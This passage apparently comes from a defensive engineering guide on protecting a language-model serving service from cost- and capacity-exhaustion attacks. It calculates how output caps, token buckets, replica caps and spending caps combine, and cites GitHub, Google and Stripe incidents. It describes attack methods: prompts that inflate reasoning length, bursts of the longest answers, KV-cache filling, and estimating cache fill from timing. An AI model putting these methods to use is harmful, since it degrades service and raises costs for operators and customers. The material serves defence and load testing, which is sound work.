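An output cap can still leave an attacker with much of the server's capacity. If hostile requests make up a share p of the traffic and each uses A times as many tokens as an ordinary one, their share of the writing work is

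p × A ÷ (p × A + 1 − p).

With 10% hostile traffic, the example service's original cap of 32,000 tokens allows an amplification factor of 80, and hostile requests take up 90% of the service's work. The cap of 3,500 reduces the factor to 8.75 and the share to 49%. In a simulation in *ReasoningBomb*, also with 10% hostile traffic and a cap of about 32,000, attackers took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. The share was below 90% because the hostile answers took, on average, only about 16 times as much computing time as the ordinary ones.

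### What nobody has tested

The models on the test servers were much smaller than today's leading ones, but larger models are vulnerable too. In *Chatter Attack*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, wrote about 12 times as much as usual on simple mathematics problems and 2.6 to 3.2 times as much on three harder sets of tasks. The researchers used the model through its public service, so they measured the length of its answers, not how well the provider's defences protected other users.

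The attackers in these studies adapted only partly to the defences. Some changed accounts or addresses, and others stayed below a known rate limit. Except for attacks that used text written to look natural, the studies don't describe attackers who learned how a particular defence worked and redesigned their requests to defeat it. Such an attacker would probably weaken detectors more than a fixed output cap, which applies to every request regardless of its content.

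None of the four studies in the table tested all the layers together. *Chatter Attack* tried its 14 settings separately, and PD3F combined scheduling with shorter answers but used no rate limits or input checks of the kind described here. The servers had a fixed size, so the tests did not cover capped autoscaling either.

Testing these defences separately can underestimate them, because each is meant to limit the attacks that the others let through. A useful test would turn on all the defences together, give the attacker many accounts and full knowledge of the limits, and include honest users who need long answers. It would also count how many of those users the service refused or cut off.

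## How are the limits set so that they work together?

Most of these studies tested one defence at a time, but an owner can calculate what the layers should allow together. In the example service, a request can contain at most 16,000 input tokens and 3,500 output tokens. A client can save up b = 14,000 output tokens and gains r = 50 a second. The autoscaler can run up to 12 replicas at $4 an hour each. For H hostile clients over t seconds, the limits combine as follows:

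- work per request ≤ input limit + output cap
- output per client ≤ b + r·t
- output for all hostile clients ≤ H × (b + r·t)
- cost per hour ≤ maximum replicas × price per replica

The number of replicas also limits the service's total output. In an hour, 100 hostile clients could use at most 19.4 million output tokens, while 12 replicas can generate 86.4 million. A thousand hostile clients could request 194 million, but the service would still generate no more than 86.4 million and the owner would pay no more than $48. The rest of the harm would fall on customers, who would get worse service.

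### What each bound assumes

| Bound | Example service | Assumption | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per request | 19,500 tokens | The server enforces both limits, gives one answer per request and stops when the gateway cancels | One request can fill several slots, or keep a slot after its client has gone |
| Output per client | 194,000 tokens in an hour | The gateways share one counter, count tokens correctly and recognise the client | With five separate counters, 64 clients can do the work of 320 |
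| Output for H clients | H × 194,000 tokens in an hour | Accounts are hard to get in large numbers | Demand has no limit, and customers lose the service |
| Cost per hour | $48 | The maximum covers machines as well as replicas, and an intruder can't change it | The bill grows with the attack |

GitHub (2026) describes a fault on 9 April in the rate limiting for the coding agent in Copilot, its AI programming assistant. When one installation exceeded its limit, the fault applied that limit to every user. About 84% of new agent sessions started late, and the wait reached 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds. An update to client software had tripled or quadrupled the calls to one internal service, which used up the limit sooner.

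Eighteen days later, scrapers overloaded GitHub's search service from more than 600,000 IP addresses, with traffic designed to stay below the public rate limits. Up to 65% of searches failed or timed out. GitHub's monitoring hadn't flagged the extra traffic as a risk, and engineers discovered its role only while fixing the outage.

A stricter limit per address would hardly have helped. If each of 600,000 addresses requested one 3,500-token answer from the example service, its 12 replicas together would need just over 24 hours to generate them all. An owner has to limit such visitors as a group, as the example service does with its separate pool for anonymous users. GitHub has since added controls that restrict anonymous traffic to protect registered users.

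### The order of setting

Most of the limits depend on another limit, so the owner should set them in this order:

1. **Traffic.** Measure the lengths of legitimate prompts and answers for at least a week, separately for each class of request. The p99 of ordinary answers is 3,000 tokens.
2. **Input limit and output cap.** Choose them from those measurements, here 16,000 and 3,500 tokens.
3. **Timeout.** Add the longest allowed wait to the time the longest answer needs: 8 + 3,500 ÷ 31.25 = 120 seconds.
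4. **Client limit.** Allow four requests in progress, set b to four times the output cap, and choose r = 50 from the logs. The memory quota must cover at least one request of the largest size.
5. **Replica cap.** Add half again to the usual peak of 8, which gives 12.
6. **Spending cap.** Set the daily amount above the cost of the busiest normal day. Eight replicas for 24 hours cost $768, so the cap is $800.

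Suppose customers complain about cut-off answers and the owner raises the output cap to 6,000 tokens. Several other settings have to change with it.

| Setting | Rule | Cap of 3,500 | Cap of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Longest wait + cap ÷ writing speed | 120 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Burst allowance b | 4 × cap | 14,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens |
| Smallest possible memory quota | Input limit + cap | 19,500 tokens | 22,000 tokens |
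| Time for a replica to finish before it stops | Timeout | 120 seconds | 200 seconds |

If the owner forgot the burst allowance, a client could have only two of these requests in progress, because each reserves 6,000 tokens. A client with a 16,000-token prompt could never start a request if the owner forgot the memory quota of 20,000.

The timeout has to be longer than the server takes to generate an answer that reaches the output cap, because a customer can still use an answer cut off at the cap, while a timeout often leads to an error and a retry. With a 90-second timeout, every answer longer than about 2,800 tokens would time out, even though the cap is 3,500.

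### The example service under attack

Suppose customers are using the full output of 4 replicas, 8,000 tokens a second, when an attack begins. In the long run, each hostile client can use 50 tokens a second, so 40 of them fill one replica and 320 fill all 8 replicas that the autoscaler can add. Those 8 replicas add at most 8 × $4 × 24 = $768 a day to the cost of the normal 4, however many clients attack.

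The bill reaches its maximum before the capacity runs out, because the autoscaler aims for 48 requests per replica and each replica has 64 slots. About 200 hostile clients can push the service to its maximum of 12 replicas. The next 120 fill the spare slots without adding to the cost, and any more compete directly with customers. If 20,000 hostile accounts attacked, each account's equal share of all 12 replicas would be little more than one token a second.

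An attacker who times requests well needs fewer clients. If 128 clients each request four of the longest answers at the same time, they fill the 8 extra replicas for 112 seconds. Their allowances are full again 280 seconds after the burst begins, and they can then repeat it.

The service is most vulnerable in the first few minutes of an attack. If its 4 normal replicas already have 48 requests each, only 64 slots are free, and 16 clients can fill them. The first additional replicas are ready after three minutes. Because the owner also limits how fast the service grows, it takes about eight minutes to reach 12 replicas.

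The figure of 320 also assumes short prompts. A client that always sends a 16,000-token prompt and asks for the longest answer reserves 19,500 tokens of KV cache almost continuously. Twenty-three such clients fill a replica's cache, so 184 can exhaust the 8 extra replicas. Wang and colleagues showed that an outsider can estimate how full a server's cache is from the pauses between tokens, so the owner should plan for 184 clients.

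A separate limit on input tokens could make this attack harder, but a low limit would also stop agents that resend their history at every step. The example service's agent runs may read 960,000 tokens in half an hour.

If the attack lasts all day, the $800 spending cap reduces the extra cost from $768 to $533, but customers have to share 4 replicas with hostile clients from late afternoon until midnight.

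### What happens without each layer

The next table shows the effect of removing or weakening one limit at a time, then of combining some of those changes. It again assumes short prompts and 4 replicas' worth of ordinary traffic. Where the output cap is 32,000, the timeout and memory quota are high enough to allow answers of that length.

| Limits in place | Hostile clients that exhaust the 8 extra replicas | Highest extra cost per day |
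|---|---|---|
| All of them | 320 | $768 |
| Output cap of 32,000, with b raised to match | 320 on average, but 128 can fill the replicas for 17 minutes at a time | $768 |
| 60 requests a minute instead of the token limit | 128 | $768 |
| 60 requests a minute, and no limit on requests in progress | 5 | $768 |
| The same, with an output cap of 32,000 | 1 | $768 |
| No replica cap | No number, because the service keeps growing | $3.20 for each hostile client |

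Raising the output cap leaves each client's long-run average unchanged, because the token bucket still allows only 50 tokens a second. But a higher cap makes bursts about nine times as long and lets each request use far more memory. Without a memory quota, three clients with the longest prompts and answers could fill a replica's cache.

Counting requests instead of tokens protects the server less, although the limit of four requests in progress prevents most of the damage. With only the request count, a client could start a 3,500-token answer every second and hold 112 slots at once.

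The replica cap lowers the bill only when an attack would otherwise add more than 8 replicas. Without the cap, the autoscaler would add a replica for every 48 hostile requests in progress, so 20,000 hostile accounts would add about 667 replicas, at a cost of $64,000 a day. If the service also counted only requests and didn't limit how many were in progress, a single client could cost $224 a day instead of $3.20, or $2,048 with an output cap of 32,000 tokens.

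If the replica cap fails, other limits can still contain the cost. Suppose 20,000 accounts attacked from midnight, but the service still added only four replicas every five minutes. Spending would take nearly three hours to reach $800, and about 140 replicas would be running by then. The spending cap would then reduce the maximum to four replicas, and the day would cost about $1,140.

### Why clients' limits may add up to more than capacity

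If a service has 1,000 customers, each entitled to 50 tokens a second, their limits add up to 50,000 tokens a second, but its 12 replicas can generate only 24,000. To guarantee every customer the full limit at once, the owner would have to run 25 replicas all the time or reduce the limit to 24 tokens a second, which is slower than the normal speed of a single answer.

Google's *Handling Overload* gives a similar example. An internal service has 10,000 processors, but the limits for its four largest customers alone add up to 13,000. The owner relies on the customers not all reaching their limits at the same time.

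A rough calculation shows when this is reasonable. Suppose each of the 1,000 customers independently uses the full limit 16% of the time and nothing otherwise. On average, 160 are active, which takes 4 replicas. The standard deviation, the usual size of the variation around that average, is

√(1,000 × 0.16 × 0.84) = 11.6 customers.

The 12 replicas can serve 480 active customers, nearly 28 standard deviations above the average. The number of active customers would practically never get that high by chance. It does when customers stop acting independently, for example because of an attack, a news event or a faulty update to software they all use. GitHub's update in April was an example.

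An owner can guarantee capacity to some customers and sell the rest without a guarantee. Cunningham proposes five classes for this. The system never takes capacity back from "dedicated" and "guaranteed" customers. It can temporarily reduce "elastic" customers below their normal allowance, and "spot" customers get only what is left over. The system can also end "preemptible" work that is already running. It uses the same figures to admit requests and to start replicas, so the owner can't guarantee more capacity than the autoscaler is allowed to provide.

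Elastic customers later get priority to make up for what they lost. The system calculates each customer's shortfall as

(normal allowance − actual use) ÷ normal allowance

and averages it over time. A customer who is entitled to 100 tokens a second but receives 60 has a shortfall of 0.4. If this continues, the typical settings multiply the customer's priority by 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. The same rule lowers the priority of customers who have used more than their allowance.

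AWS also lets customers exceed their limits at quiet times. Yanacek, in *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, explains that Amazon may give this excess traffic lower priority than requests within other clients' limits. On the example service, the gateway could raise a client's limit from 50 to 100 tokens a second while fewer than half the slots are busy. It should allow this only on replicas already running, or the extra use could make the autoscaler start more.

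### When one layer works against another

A timeout that is too short can make the autoscaler add capacity for answers that nobody receives. Suppose 98 of every 100 answers take 12.8 seconds and two take 100 seconds, for a total of 1,454 seconds of slot time. With a 90-second timeout and two retries, the two long requests each use 270 seconds and fail, which raises the total to 1,794. If the service had 192 requests in progress before, it would now have about 237, and the autoscaler would start a fifth replica. The long requests would still fail, because another replica wouldn't shorten their answers.

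Retries can make an overload worse. Google calculates that three attempts per request can almost triple the traffic. Limiting retries to 10% of a client's requests keeps traffic to about 1.1 times what it would be without retries.

A fault in a service that requests depend on can also cause pointless scaling. In an example from Google's *Managing Load*, a database or other service stops responding. Requests get stuck and use up resources, so the autoscaler starts more servers. These send more traffic to the failing service and may stop it from recovering. Google recommends a maximum number of servers, a deadline for every request, and a switch that lets staff turn off autoscaling quickly.

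The same chapter describes how retries overwhelmed the mobile game Pokémon GO in 2016. Its developer, Niantic, had tested for five times its most optimistic traffic estimate, but launch traffic was nearly 50 times the estimate. After the game later moved to another load balancer, its servers became very slow instead of refusing requests, and both the load balancer and players' phones retried. Because the phones received errors at the same time, they also retried at the same time, causing spikes of up to 20 times the previous peak.

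Google first enlarged the group of load balancers serving Niantic's game, but this only moved the overload to Niantic's servers. The service recovered after Google limited the traffic it accepted for the game, and Niantic could then add capacity. The owner of an overloaded model server should probably limit demand first too, since new GPU replicas take minutes to start.

But a limit can hide demand from the autoscaler. If the example service refused every request beyond 48 per replica, the average could never rise above the target of 48, and the autoscaler would never add a replica. Yanacek warns that this can happen when a service starts refusing requests at about the same processor load that should trigger scaling. The example service actually has 64 slots per replica and lets about 40 more requests wait, so the average can reach about 104.

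A surge of ten times normal traffic would still produce a reading of no more than 104. To make the service scale sooner, the owner can include refused requests in the measurement. The owner should count only requests that the gateway refused for lack of capacity. Requests over a client's own limit would be refused however many replicas were running, so counting them could let an attacker cause scaling with requests that the service would never answer.

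Quick refusals can also cause a load balancer to send traffic to the wrong servers. Google describes a fictional shop with servers in three regions. When one region is overloaded, it returns errors, which use very little processor time. The load balancer treats this region as efficient and sends it more customers, while the other two are nearly idle. On a model service, a replica that fails every request immediately always has free slots and may attract most of the traffic. The load balancer should treat an error as a sign that the replica is full or faulty.

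Limits inside the service need to fit the traffic the gateway admits. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports that on 19 May 2026 a new feature increased calls to an internal component that two services shared. Together, the two services exceeded the component's rate limit, and about 13% of Copilot's API requests failed at the worst point. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* recommends separate limits for each customer at every shared component, including memory and tools. A limit at the gateway alone doesn't control what a long-running agent does after the gateway admits it.

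The spending cap can undo an increase in the replica cap. Suppose the example service has spent $600 by 4 p.m., and the person on duty raises the replica cap to 20 for a genuine surge. At $80 an hour, spending reaches $800 at 6:30 p.m. The software then cuts the service to 4 replicas while customers are still arriving. Whoever approves the extra replicas should see how much of the daily budget is left and ask the person responsible for the spending cap to raise it too.

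### Trying a limit before enforcing it

An owner can first run a new limit in log-only mode, in which the gateway lets every request through but records those it would have refused. Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* describes this practice at the payments company Stripe. Engineers there examine the traffic each limiter would have blocked, adjust the threshold, and sometimes help a customer change its software before enforcement begins.

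Each limit should have its own log-only mode. Engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, originally had one switch for all their rate limits. According to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, they added a setting for each policy, which lets them test a new limit while the existing ones stay in force.

When a rate limit is tested in log-only mode, the gateway has to subtract tokens only for requests the limit would have allowed. A token bucket normally subtracts nothing when it refuses a request. If the log-only version also subtracted tokens for requests it would have refused, the allowance would fall far below zero and the logs would show too many refusals.

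The owner can test several settings more quickly by replaying recorded traffic through a simulation of all the limits. The recording needs only the time, client, class, and input and output lengths of each request, so the owner doesn't have to keep customers' text. Each request should pass through the limits in their real order. This shows how many customers the limits would refuse altogether, and which limit would refuse each one first. Neither method shows how many clients would slow down after a refusal and how many would retry.

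Enforcement can then begin gradually. The *Rate limit* page in the documentation for Envoy, a widely used open-source gateway, describes a setting that enforces decisions on only a percentage of requests. For a model service, it's better to enforce the limit on a percentage of clients. If the gateway enforced it on a random 10% of requests, most rejected clients could get through by retrying once, so the test would understate how much full enforcement would inconvenience them.

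A faulty limit can do harm even when it is introduced gradually. GitHub (2025) reports that a partly deployed change to a global rate limiter blocked all requests to most Copilot features for 25 minutes. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026), a configuration meant for staff tests reached real users in March 2026. Between 32% and 66% of active users on the individual plans got unexpected refusals during the two and a half hours before GitHub reversed it. Reversing the change ended the problem in both cases, so staff need a way to turn a limit off immediately.

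The owner also has to decide what happens if the rate limiter fails. Tarjan recommends letting requests through, so that a fault in the limiter doesn't stop the service. On a model server, this would let an attacker remove the client limit by overloading the limiter. A safer fallback is for each gateway to limit each client to four requests in progress, using a count kept in its own memory. With five gateways, a client could then have up to 20 requests in progress, but the output cap, timeout and replica cap would still apply.

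### Load tests with costly requests

A load test that uses only ordinary requests can miss the attacks these limits are meant to stop. *Chatter Attack* made answers up to 31.5 times as long as normal, so a test should include requests that use the longest permitted prompts and answers. On a separate test server, the owner can turn off the model's end marker so that answers reach the length cap.

Yanacek advises testing a service far beyond the point where it breaks. The main measurement is goodput, the number of requests per second that finish successfully while the client is still waiting. It should rise with traffic until the service is full and then stay level. If goodput falls, the service is wasting work on requests that fail. Engineers can reach the breaking point with less traffic by removing servers during the test.

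For the example service, one replica at $4 an hour is enough to check most of the calculations.

| Test on one replica | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Typical requests at 5, 10 and 20 a second | About 5 answers a second at every level |
| 16 clients start four of the longest answers each | All slots are busy for 112 seconds |
| 40 clients request long answers at their full permitted rate | All slots are busy on average |
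| 23 clients send the longest prompts and ask for the longest answers | The cache is nearly full, but the server evicts no requests |
| Clients disconnect after one second | Slots become free within seconds, and each client still pays for the tokens written |

Tests of the limits should run real customers' traffic, ideally replayed from a recording, alongside the hostile requests. The owner needs to measure customers' waiting times from the client's side, because the server's figures leave out requests that never reached it. The gateway should also record response times for refused requests separately. If it refuses 60% of requests within milliseconds, the overall median response time will be very low even when the answered requests are very slow.

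A final test should run several replicas with autoscaling on. It can show whether the other parts of the service handle the load from 12 replicas, and whether the spending cap reduces the number of replicas.

### A budget for wrongly refused requests

Yanacek calls it a false positive when a service refuses a request it had capacity for, and says Amazon aims for load shedding to produce none. A per-client limit can't meet that goal, because it sometimes refuses customers while slots are free. The service's owner should therefore decide how many false positives are acceptable.

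The example service's logs show that in one week it refused 9 of 1,000 legitimate clients at least once because of the token limit and 11 because of the input limit. Together, the limits affected at most 20 clients, since some may have exceeded both. The owner might allow refusals to affect at most 20 clients in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000 requests from established accounts. If refusals exceed either maximum, the owner finds the limit responsible and raises it, or moves the affected customers to a separate class.

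Such a budget is more useful than a general promise. GitHub sets Copilot's weekly token limits so that "most users will not be impacted", which would still be true if a limit stopped 4 in 10 users. The budget should also include answers cut short by the output cap, because a customer may find these as annoying as a refusal. The cap cuts off 0.6% of ordinary answers.

Alarms tell the owner when actual use no longer fits the assumptions. Envoy Gateway's *RateLimit Observability* describes separate counts for refused requests and for requests that came close to a limit, which give an earlier warning. The example service has alarms for:

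- established accounts that are close to their limits in unusual numbers;
- more than 1.2% of answers reaching the output cap, twice the normal share;
- writing speed below 25 tokens a second;
- any refusals for lack of capacity while fewer than 12 replicas are running;
- requests that gateways admitted under the fallback limit because the rate limiter had failed.

The alarms have to cover groups of clients as well as individuals. If 320 accounts attack while staying within their limits, no single account looks unusual, but the number of accounts near their limit rises sharply. A slower attack may show up only as a rise in the share of answers that reach the output cap.

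Refusals should also become rarer from one layer to the next. In one month at Stripe, the request rate limiter refused millions of requests, the limit on requests in progress refused 12,000, and the last load-shedding layer refused only 100. If the last layer suddenly refuses thousands, the earlier layers are letting through requests they should have stopped.

### Recalibrating after a model change

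A token limit can suddenly become too low when a new model writes more for the same question. GitHub's *Copilot update* (2026) explains that the company's rate limiter had been undercounting tokens from newer models. When engineers corrected the count in March 2026, the configured limits took full effect and blocked many people with normal usage, because the newer models used so many tokens. GitHub raised the limits within a few days.

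Suppose the example service switches to a model that uses 50% more tokens for every answer, mostly for hidden reasoning, at the same speed and price per replica. If the owner keeps a customer's limit at 50 tokens a second, that customer gets a third fewer answers. The owner can instead raise the limits by 50%.

| Setting or result | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| p99 answer | 3,000 tokens | 4,500 tokens |
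| Output cap | 3,500 tokens | 5,250 tokens |
| Timeout | 120 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Client limit r | 50 tokens a second | 75 tokens a second |
| Burst allowance b | 14,000 tokens | 21,000 tokens |
| Replicas for ordinary traffic | 4 | 6 |
| Hostile clients that exhaust the rest, with a cap of 12 | 320 | 160 |
| Replica cap that keeps the number at 320 | 12 | 18 |

With 18 replicas, the maximum cost rises from $1,152 to $1,728 a day, and the owner also has to raise the daily spending cap. If that is too expensive, the owner can keep 12 replicas and accept that it takes only half as many hostile clients to exhaust them, or reduce the model's default amount of reasoning.

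Before switching to a new model, the owner should run it on a sample of traffic and measure its answers by class. A new tokeniser also requires a new input limit, because it may split the same document into a different number of tokens. If the GPUs or serving software change, the owner has to measure writing speed and memory again, even if the model stays the same.
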